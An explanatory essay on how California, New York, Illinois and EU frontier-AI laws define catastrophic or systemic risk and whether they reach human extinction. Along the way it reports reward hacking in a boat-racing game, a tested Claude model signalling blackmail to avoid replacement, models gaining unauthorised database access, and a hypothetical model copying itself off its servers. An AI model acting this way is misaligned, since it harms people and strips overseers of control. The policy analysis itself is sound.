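# Mass-casualty thresholds in frontier AI laws and the risk of human extinction

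## Frontier AI laws and the extinction question

Frontier AI laws impose duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025 and Illinois did in 2026, while the European Union regulates these models through one chapter of its broader AI Act. All four require developers to plan for very large harms, document the plan, and report certain incidents to a public authority.

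The three American laws define very large harms by numerical thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The crash of one full airliner can exceed it. Public debate over these laws, however, has often been about human extinction. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote in Fortune that the bill aimed to limit "the most existential threats" of AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024), in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. The Action Fund is the advocacy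 arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Several hundred AI experts signed it, including the heads of major AI companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), cited that statement in its analysis of the successor bill. Critics have also linked the bills to extinction, attacking them as responses to a speculative fear.

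The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the findings or definitions of SB 53, whose text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation. The closest reference in the findings is to "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions", for which the legislature gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. About eight billion people are alive today, roughly 160 million times the law's casualty threshold. Either the threshold serves in some way as a proxy for extinction risk, or the statutes address a different risk from the one debated in arguments about them.

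### What counts as a frontier model

The American statutes define a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A foundation model becomes a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 computing operations. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to reach that total, which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The Assembly committee's account of SB 1047 wrongly gives the figure as operations "per second".

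A cut-off of this kind is a compute threshold. It sorts models by the amount of computation used to train them and does not measure harm. It differs from the harm threshold (the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's own safety plan calls for more safeguards. A developer might tighten its controls once a model can give a novice real help in making a pathogen. SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they set and assess capability thresholds, but lets them choose the levels.

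The Assembly committee explained the use of computation as a test by noting that AI has progressed mostly through scaling up the resources used in training, so the most capable models at any time are generally those trained with the most computation. Regulators can also apply the test before anyone knows what a model can do. But a model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones. The legislature largely accepted this in SB 53, which found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

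A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As computing grows cheaper, models that are no longer near the frontier will cross 10^26, while better training methods may produce dangerous abilities below it. To address this, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The legislature would still have to pass any change, because it removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

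### Misalignment, loss of control and the scale of disaster

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The Assembly committee gives the example of a system that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was training to play a boat-racing video game. The training rewarded points, and the system could collect more of them by circling in a harbour, ramming other boats and catching fire than by finishing the race. The system did what its rewards favoured, but the rewards poorly described what the people training it wanted.

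The same committee collected more worrying cases from tests of language models. In one, researchers let a Claude model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer. The researchers had set up this situation deliberately, and the committee noted that experts disagreed considerably about how much such results reveal about real use. By late 2026 there was also evidence from outside laboratories. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes formerly hypothetical risks as serious and documented, and mentions models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

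Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A misaligned system does not necessarily cause loss of control, since anybody could have switched off the boat game. The system must also be able to evade correction, or people must depend on it so heavily that they cannot realistically withdraw it. SB 53 and the Illinois act both use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it, so developers must judge how much failed oversight is enough.

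Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. The second part of this definition matters here because it does not depend on the number of deaths. It might include a world in which people survived but could never again govern themselves. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers any disaster on a world scale, whether or not humanity survives it. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. AI might contribute to either kind of disaster if people misuse it, for example to make a biological weapon, or if a misaligned system escapes control.

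The legal term "catastrophic risk" can be confusing because it covers events far too small to count as global catastrophes. SB 53, New York's amended law and the Illinois act all tie the term to the 50-death and $1 billion figures. The EU's term, "systemic risk", has no casualty number.

### Who is covered

The American laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's bill originally set this threshold at $100 million, but legislators raised it in response to opposition.

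Large frontier developers have more duties than other frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, which are certain serious events involving its models, and must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the safety plan at the centre of these laws. They must also include summaries of their risk assessments in their transparency reports, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

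Whether a developer must publish a safety plan depends on its revenue, regardless of how much funding it has. A company that had raised several billion dollars from investors but sold almost nothing could legally train a model as powerful as any in the world without publishing one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also limits its main penalties (up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones) to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report a death would be breaking the law but would not face those penalties.

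Governments mostly fall outside these laws. The list in Illinois's definition of a "person" ends with nongovernmental organisations, so a state agency that trained its own model would not be a frontier developer. All three states exclude risks from lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. Businesses that only use a frontier model have no duties under SB 53 or New York's law. SB 1047 would have extended obligations to firms that supply computing power and to auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The comparison also finds that the EU's thresholds are lower than the American ones and that the EU can directly designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk.

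### The laws and their dates

| Law | Decision | Takes effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Veto, 29 September 2024 | Never | Dead |
| California SB 53 | Signature, 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Signature, 19 December 2025; amendment, 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signature, 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 | Enacted, not yet in effect |
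| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Adoption, June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | In force |

Governor Newsom's veto message is dated 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, the Office of the Governor of California announced the new law in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

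Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the December article and replaced it with a new one. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the result as closer to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Figures that commentators took from the December version no longer apply, though some still circulate.

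Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a legislation tracker that cites the governor's own release. Law firms differ by a day on the date, but CBS News reported a Monday signing in *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, and 6 July was a Monday. The act is the first in the country to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It takes effect in stages, and during 2027 Illinois will require incident reports, transparency reports and a registration filing, but no published safety plan.

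These laws could still change. CSIS reports that the Trump administration has persistently opposed state AI laws, setting up a task force by executive order in December 2025 to challenge them in court and calling on Congress in March 2026 to override them. California, meanwhile, is considering stricter rules. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors placed inside companies, and emergency shutdown powers.

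### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether these are "extinction laws" tend to conflate questions that need different kinds of evidence. To find out whether concern about extinction motivated the laws, one would look at who drafted, sponsored and lobbied for the bills and what they said at the time. Even clear evidence that it did would not settle what the final statutes cover, because legislators bargain. SB 53, for example, lost its requirement for independent audits before it passed, and its maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

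Human extinction would exceed the definitions' 50-person threshold, but whether the definitions cover it also depends on their other conditions. The risk must be foreseeable and material, the harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control. A sudden engineered pandemic might meet every condition, but a gradual surrender of human control over years would be much harder to fit because the harm could not be traced to a single incident.

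Whether SB 53's duties help against misalignment depends less on the law's motive or wording than on what companies disclose and what officials do with it. The law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. A large developer must follow its own published framework, and the state does not dictate what that framework permits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy, in which the state trusts companies to manage risk and checks what they report. One of those colleagues, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was among the experts behind the California report on which the law draws. A law of this kind could fully cover extinction in its text and still fail to reveal a misaligned system, or it could expose dangerous behaviour early even if legislators had never considered extinction. The official record is still thin, since California's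 Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, does not have to begin its annual public summaries until 1 January 2027.

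## How American bills define mass harm

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. Their wording developed from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the RAISE Act as Hochul first signed it, both of which used the term "critical harm" instead. Those two texts differ from the current laws on how many people must be killed or injured, whether the harm must come from one event, and what the AI model must have done.

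### Critical harm in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed in August 2024, listed four kinds of critical harm. A harm counted only if a covered model had "caused or materially enabled" it. Broadly, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million.

The weapons limb applied when somebody made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and mass casualties followed. Legislators did not define "mass casualties" or set a minimum number. They also set no dollar threshold as an alternative, so a radiological device that made a city centre unusable but hurt few people would have had to qualify some other way.

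Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure counted if they led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. This applied whether the model carried out the attack itself or gave a person "precise instructions" for it. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would seriously affect security, public health or safety in California, so a foreign power grid would not normally have qualified.

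The autonomous-crime clause had the same two thresholds. It applied when a model acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, a category that covers a large part of the penal code.

The last category was a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. It let the state deal with disasters that nobody had thought to list, but it left developers unsure what they had to guard against, because the bill gave no method for comparing the severity of, say, a banking collapse and a nerve gas attack.

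An earlier draft of SB 1047, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, was based on "hazardous capability", meaning a model's capacity to enable harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. Only the weapons provision mentioned mass casualties, and the provisions on cyberattacks and autonomous crime used only the $500 million figure. By June 2024 the bill was based on harms instead of capabilities and had added mass casualties to both of those provisions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The June wording also let cyberattack damage add up over "multiple related incidents", and the final text kept that idea with the phrase "series of cyberattacks". Ten linked attacks costing $60 million each could therefore have met the threshold together.

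### The original RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". Both figures date from the first printed version of the Senate bill.

A harm could qualify only if someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if a model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition did not list cyberattacks separately, though an attack that a model ran by itself would usually have been a crime and so could qualify under the second condition. The harm did not have to come from one event. The act listed a model's escape from control among the things a developer had to test for, but not as a separate way for a harm to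 qualify.

The act also had a rule for harm that someone else caused using a developer's model. If an extremist had used a model to make a nerve agent and released it in a station, the deaths would have counted against the developer only if its activities were a substantial factor in them, if the extremist's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence", and if better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer could have argued that no single terrorist attack, however deadly, is a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. Since most weapons scenarios involve such a person, the rule might have greatly weakened the weapons route.

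None of this is current law. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, refers to "more than fifty people".

### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk exists when a developer's work with a frontier model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The model must also do one of three listed things in that incident. The enacted text in the AGORA archive leaves most of the definition's terms undefined. A separate clause requires courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, which would help the state in a doubtful case.

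The risk must be "foreseeable and material". Lawyers generally call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. The statute sets no probability for either term. It does not settle whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per year is material, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

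The risk must be that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. This requires less than causing the harm. If chemists make a weapon with a model's help, they are the main cause of the deaths, but the model may still have contributed materially. The listed activities go well beyond public release. Storage could cover a model that a company never sold but guarded so badly that thieves copied it, and use could cover a model that runs only inside the company.

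The threshold for human harm is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The natural reading adds the dead and the injured together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough, as would 51 serious injuries and no deaths. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless summarised the September 2025 bill as dealing with risks that would result in "more than 50 deaths", and that shorthand is still used. The statute does not define serious injury. Elsewhere it refers to "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that the plain word "injury" in this definition includes severe psychological harm.

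SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which would include stolen funds, data and patents as well as buildings. Only damage to property or loss of it counts toward the threshold. If a blackout stopped a region's factories for a week, the spoiled goods and burnt-out equipment would count, but the lost sales probably would not. SB 1047 referred simply to "damage", which is broader. It would also have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year from 2026. SB 53 has no such rule, so its $1 billion threshold will fall slowly in real terms. The Department of Technology's yearly review may not correct this, because the legislature limited that review to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

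All the harm must arise "from a single incident", but the deaths themselves can be far apart. If someone released a pathogen once and it killed people on four continents over eight months, all those deaths would arise from one incident. The drafting history suggests that legislators meant to exclude harm that builds up through many small, separate events. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators had removed "scheme" and "course of conduct" by September, and a court would probably treat that deletion as deliberate.

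### What the model must do

An incident qualifies only if it involves a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
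- evading the control of its developer or user.

Weapons assistance is the only item that covers ordinary misuse, where a person decides to do harm and the model helps. The word "expert-level" excludes help that could be found in any beginner's textbook.

The second item covers cyberattacks and the listed crimes only when they occur without meaningful human oversight. The July draft, from two months earlier, was broader and included a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". SB 1047 had included a model that gave precise instructions for one. Under the enacted text, a criminal who used a frontier model to write malware, chose the targets personally and shut down a hospital network would fall outside this item, because a human directed the attack. The same model would fall inside it if the criminal gave it a general goal and left it to work alone. Cases between those two will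 depend largely on how much involvement makes oversight "meaningful".

The comparison with human crime avoids the question of whether a machine can be guilty, but murder depends on a state of mind as well as a death. A human who cut the power to a hospital as a side effect of pursuing some other goal might be guilty of murder, of a lesser offence such as manslaughter, or of nothing, depending on what that person knew and intended. It is therefore unclear how to classify the same act by an unsupervised model. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 dealt with this by imagining a human "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 has no such phrase, and its list of crimes leaves out manslaughter. This gap matters for misalignment because many of the accidents that researchers worry about involve a system that causes harm without aiming to.

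Evading control may fill part of the gap, because it requires no crime or weapon. It also comes closest to what AI researchers mean by loss of control. Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act made it a separate kind of qualifying conduct. However, the word "evading" suggests that people are trying to control the model, so it would be harder to apply to a model that everyone trusted and nobody tried to stop until it was too late.

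The legislature took its reason for choosing these three kinds of conduct from the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. That group advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that foundation models add to that already posed by tools such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September that each kind of conduct had previously required expert knowledge. A search engine might point someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one. This explanation suits weapons and cyberattacks well, but it suits theft and assault less well because people have always managed those without expertise. Theft and assault could now happen without a person directing them, however, and the committee also mentioned that models can operate with little or no human prompting.

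### The exclusions

Three exclusions follow from the same principle or from the limits of state power. The most important is that, under SB 53, a risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. If a model repeats the recipe for a poison from a library book, the developer has added little to the danger. But the exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival's chatbot, because that is also a foundation model. SB 1047 was more lenient on this point because it accepted any source other than a covered model, which could have included a smaller AI system. However, it also required the information to be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". SB 53 dropped that condition, so a paper in a specialist journal might now be enough.

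The exclusion for combined software covers harm in which a frontier model was one component among several and did not materially contribute. For example, if an airline used a frontier model to answer customers' questions and a plane crashed because a separate maintenance program failed, the law would not cover the crash. The remaining exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which matters most for military and intelligence uses. In a separate section, California and New York also provide that a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property.

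SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" twice. The second definition, which applies to whistleblower protections, refers to a foundation model instead of a frontier model. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected for reporting a danger from one of its smaller models, even though the company's safety plan need not cover that model.

### From an outcome to a prospect

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as an event in which people die or property is destroyed. It dealt with the possibility of such an event in a separate duty, which required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. SB 53 includes the possibility in the definition itself, using the term "catastrophic risk."

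That move changed the test developers apply. Deciding whether a risk is unreasonable means weighing the likelihood and size of the harm, the model's benefits, and what more the developer could have done. A developer could accept that its model might contribute to a disaster and still argue that the risk was reasonable. Under SB 53, the risk need only be foreseeable and material, so even an extremely useful and very well-guarded model can pose a catastrophic risk.

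The bills also attach different duties to their definitions. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 requires large developers to assess, manage and disclose catastrophic risks. A broad definition burdens developers less when it triggers a duty to document risks than when it triggers a ban. That probably helps explain why legislators could lower the casualty figure while answering industry's objections, though no legislator appears to have said so.

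Because "catastrophic risk" now means a possibility, the statute's list of reportable incidents refers to the actual event as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". For an event with 60 deaths to meet that description, someone must also show that the risk was foreseeable and material beforehand. A developer that had tested for the danger and found none would have a serious argument that the risk was not foreseeable, even though almost any risk looks foreseeable after a disaster.

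### How the numbers changed

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Must the harm come from one event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | No, a series of cyberattacks could count |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |
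| RAISE Act, signed December 2025, since repealed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |

California lowered its bill's casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 between July and early September 2025. In the same period it removed schemes and courses of conduct, limited the cyberattacks covered to those without human oversight, and merged a separate list of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the late amendments as narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The lower threshold broadened the bill, and the committee did not include it in its list of significant changes. It may have been a trade for the single-incident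 rule, but that is a guess.

Nobody seems to have given a public reason for any of the numbers. SB 53's findings do not mention them. The committee's 29-page September analysis explains the choice of conduct, but not why the line falls at 50 people or $1 billion. New York's original act had no findings section. Anyone who claims that 50 was based on airliners, terrorist attacks or pandemics is supplying a reason that the legislature did not give.

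The reason for New York's change is better documented, but it also has nothing to do with the casualty figure. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would place broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She and the legislature responded by adopting California's wording. This widened the definition by lowering the casualty figure, adding evading control as a qualifying kind of conduct, and removing the rule about intervening human actors. It also narrowed the definition by adding the single-incident condition and the exclusion for public information, and by replacing the general reference to crimes with cyberattacks and four named offences.

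An amendment that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed in the Illinois General Assembly on 11 May 2026 replaced the whole of SB 315 and introduced the term "catastrophic risk". The enacted version, *Public Act 104-0538*, uses the common thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the common single-incident condition. DWT's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), includes fraud among the listed crimes, but the text the General Assembly passed names only murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretence. A separate Illinois bill to limit developers' liability, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), still uses the older term "critical harms".

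The definition shared by California, New York and Illinois also matters in other states. Legislators estimate that the three states represent about 40% of the American AI market (Capitol News Illinois, 2026), and a company is unlikely to assess its models against a different definition of catastrophe for customers elsewhere in the country.

### Five test cases

Suppose that 60 people in different towns each ask the same frontier model how to poison someone, and each kills one victim. The current definition does not cover these deaths, although they exceed its threshold of 50, because they arise from 60 incidents rather than one. Poison in a cup of tea also may not be a "chemical weapon", a term the statute leaves undefined, and the item on unsupervised crime does not apply because a human carried out each killing. A prosecutor might argue that the failure of the model's safeguards was the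 single incident, but this reading is strained because the model gave help 60 separate times. It would be more plausible if one poisoner had used the model once and contaminated one batch of medicine. The original RAISE Act, since repealed, would not have covered the 60 deaths either, because its threshold was 100. However, it might have covered 100 such poisonings, which the current laws do not, because it had no single-incident condition.

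Suppose that a frontier model, working without supervision, attacks a hospital's computer network. Ventilators and infusion pumps fail, and 51 patients are seriously injured, but none dies. This just meets the casualty threshold, since 50 patients would not be enough. Unsupervised cyberattacks are on the list of conduct, and all the injuries come from one attack. If the risk of such an attack was foreseeable and material, the case meets the definition in all three states. It would have fallen well short under the original RAISE Act. Under SB 1047, the answer would have depended on whether 51 injured people are "mass casualties", a term that in everyday use can include the wounded.

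The California and New York laws both exclude a loss in the value of equity from the damage that counts toward their $1 billion thresholds. If a frontier model broke into a company's systems by itself and investors reacted by selling the shares, their losses would not count. Without the exclusion, a 0.1% fall in the share price of a company worth $2 trillion would be a $2 billion loss, twice the threshold. The exclusion applies only to the shares, so if the model also stole $1.1 billion from the company's accounts, the theft alone would exceed the threshold. New York's original RAISE Act had no such exclusion, and a shareholder could have argued that a fall in share price damaged "rights in money or property".

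The fourth case is a model that copies itself out of its developer's servers but causes no deaths or damage. This would not have been a critical harm under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act. Under the current definition, whether it counts as a catastrophic risk depends on what the copy could do next. Leaving the servers without permission is a clear example of evading control. If the model has strong hacking skills or knows how to make a pathogen, there may well be a foreseeable and material risk that its escape will contribute to more than 50 deaths, which is legally a catastrophic risk even before anyone is harmed. If the model can do little more than draft emails, the same escape probably poses no catastrophic risk. Experts who agree on all the facts of the escape could still disagree about its legal status if they disagree about the model's abilities. Whether the developer would have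 to report the escape depends on further conditions.

A single event that killed everyone would meet both the casualty threshold and the single-incident requirement. It would fit the item on weapons if a terrorist group released an engineered virus that a frontier model had helped it design, or the item on evading control if a model escaped its developer's control and then killed people by any means. The developer only needs to be able to foresee more than 50 deaths from the incident, so a company that dismisses the possibility of human extinction must still treat help with a pandemic virus as a catastrophic risk.

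Some routes to extinction would fall outside the definition. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would apply even if the federal government lawfully gave a frontier model a role in its nuclear forces and the result was a war that nobody survived. The definition also does not clearly cover a model that remained under human supervision and contributed to human extinction without helping to make a weapon. SB 1047's catch-all might have covered that case, because extinction is surely a grave harm of at least comparable severity.

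Where the definition covers extinction, it does not put it in a separate category. Nobody would be left to enforce the law after an extinction, so developers and regulators could act only on the risk beforehand. The statute puts that risk in the same class as a risk of 51 serious injuries, and a large developer that identified either one would have the same duties to assess it, manage it and publish a summary.

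## How the EU defines systemic risk without a casualty number

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the American 50-person threshold. Its rules for the most capable general-purpose models depend on "systemic risk", which the Act defines without any number of deaths, injuries or euros. Providers, the companies that put models on the market, have to judge how severe and widespread the harm from their models could be, and the European Commission can disagree with their judgment.

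### The definition, element by element

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, a page from an online edition of the Act, prints the definition beside the rules that rely on it. A systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale across the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many users or because they cause, or could foreseeably cause, harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

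High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, a definition that the Future of Life Institute prints with recital 111. Systemic risk is therefore relative to the frontier. A model that led the field in 2024 may have no high-impact capabilities by 2027, although it can still do everything it did before. Like the American exclusion for public information, the rule focuses on the danger that the newest models add. Oddly, if a dozen older models could all guide a novice through making a pathogen, a literal reading would no longer treat that danger as specific to the frontier, even though more people could exploit it.

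The definition probably refers to the Union market because the Act's legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. This condition excludes little in practice, since any disaster that hurt many Europeans would also disrupt European trade. A catastrophe confined to another continent would be harder to fit within the definition.

The list of harms goes beyond death and property damage. If employers across Europe used one model to screen job applicants and it systematically rejected disabled people, the harm to fundamental rights could count even if no one was injured. Article 3(2) of the Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The American definition treats everything above 50 casualties alike, but under the EU definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people is a graver risk than the same chance of killing a hundred.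 Article 3(65) doesn't mention extinction, but a provider that read the two definitions together would have to give extinction more weight than an equally probable local disaster.

The value chain consists of the businesses that build products on a model and the people who use those products. The clearest case of harm that propagates at scale is a fault in one model that spreads to thousands of applications at once. A terrorist who uses a model once to design a weapon is a less obvious case, so the drafters named weapons in the Act's recitals.

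### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk category if suitable technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American compute threshold, so the supercomputer that would need a little over three years to reach 10^26 operations would reach 10^25 in about four months.

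According to EY (2025), a provider can contest the presumption by arguing, in its notification to the Commission, that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, which partly addresses Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. But the model must still be general-purpose, meaning it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A program that only designed proteins would not qualify, however useful it was to a weapons maker.

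Another gap is that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept its strongest model permanently in its research department might therefore argue that the law never covered the model. California's definition of catastrophic risk is better on this point because it expressly includes storage and internal use, and a misaligned model could cause a loss of control without ever going on sale.

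In July 2025, the threshold of 10^25 operations covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years, although they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 providers. Their statement is printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI was tracking around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26, according to CSIS.

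The Commission can change the threshold more easily than an American state can. It does so by adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period that can be extended by another three. In California, the legislature would have to pass a new law. The chairs asked the Commission to use this power, or to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Raising the threshold would free smaller companies from heavy duties, but it would also reduce protection against a dangerous model trained cheaply.

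### What recital 110 covers

Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They create no duties, but courts and officials use them to interpret the articles. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

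The same recital covers misalignment. Among the risks that international work has identified, it lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists the risks of models copying themselves, training other models, controlling physical systems or interfering with critical infrastructure. A model's autonomy and access to tools are among the conditions that can increase the risk. SB 53's findings also name loss of control, but they do not connect it with misalignment.

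The largest disaster that recital 110 describes is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". A city has far more than 50 people but only a small fraction of humanity. This suggests that the legislators were picturing regional emergencies, although the recital presents its examples as a non-exhaustive list and so doesn't rule out larger disasters.

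### The risks every signatory must assess

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted its chapter on the most capable models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), after several rounds of comment from companies and civil society.

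Companies that sign the chapter must always assess four risks. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks that their model might pose to health, safety, rights and society. A company cannot skip assessing one of the four because it thinks the danger is remote, though it may conclude after the assessment that its model's contribution to the risk is acceptable.

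The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible source, along with deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The description does not require any deaths or an escape by the model. It could also cover a model that people had stopped trying to control, a case that SB 53's word "evading" fits poorly.

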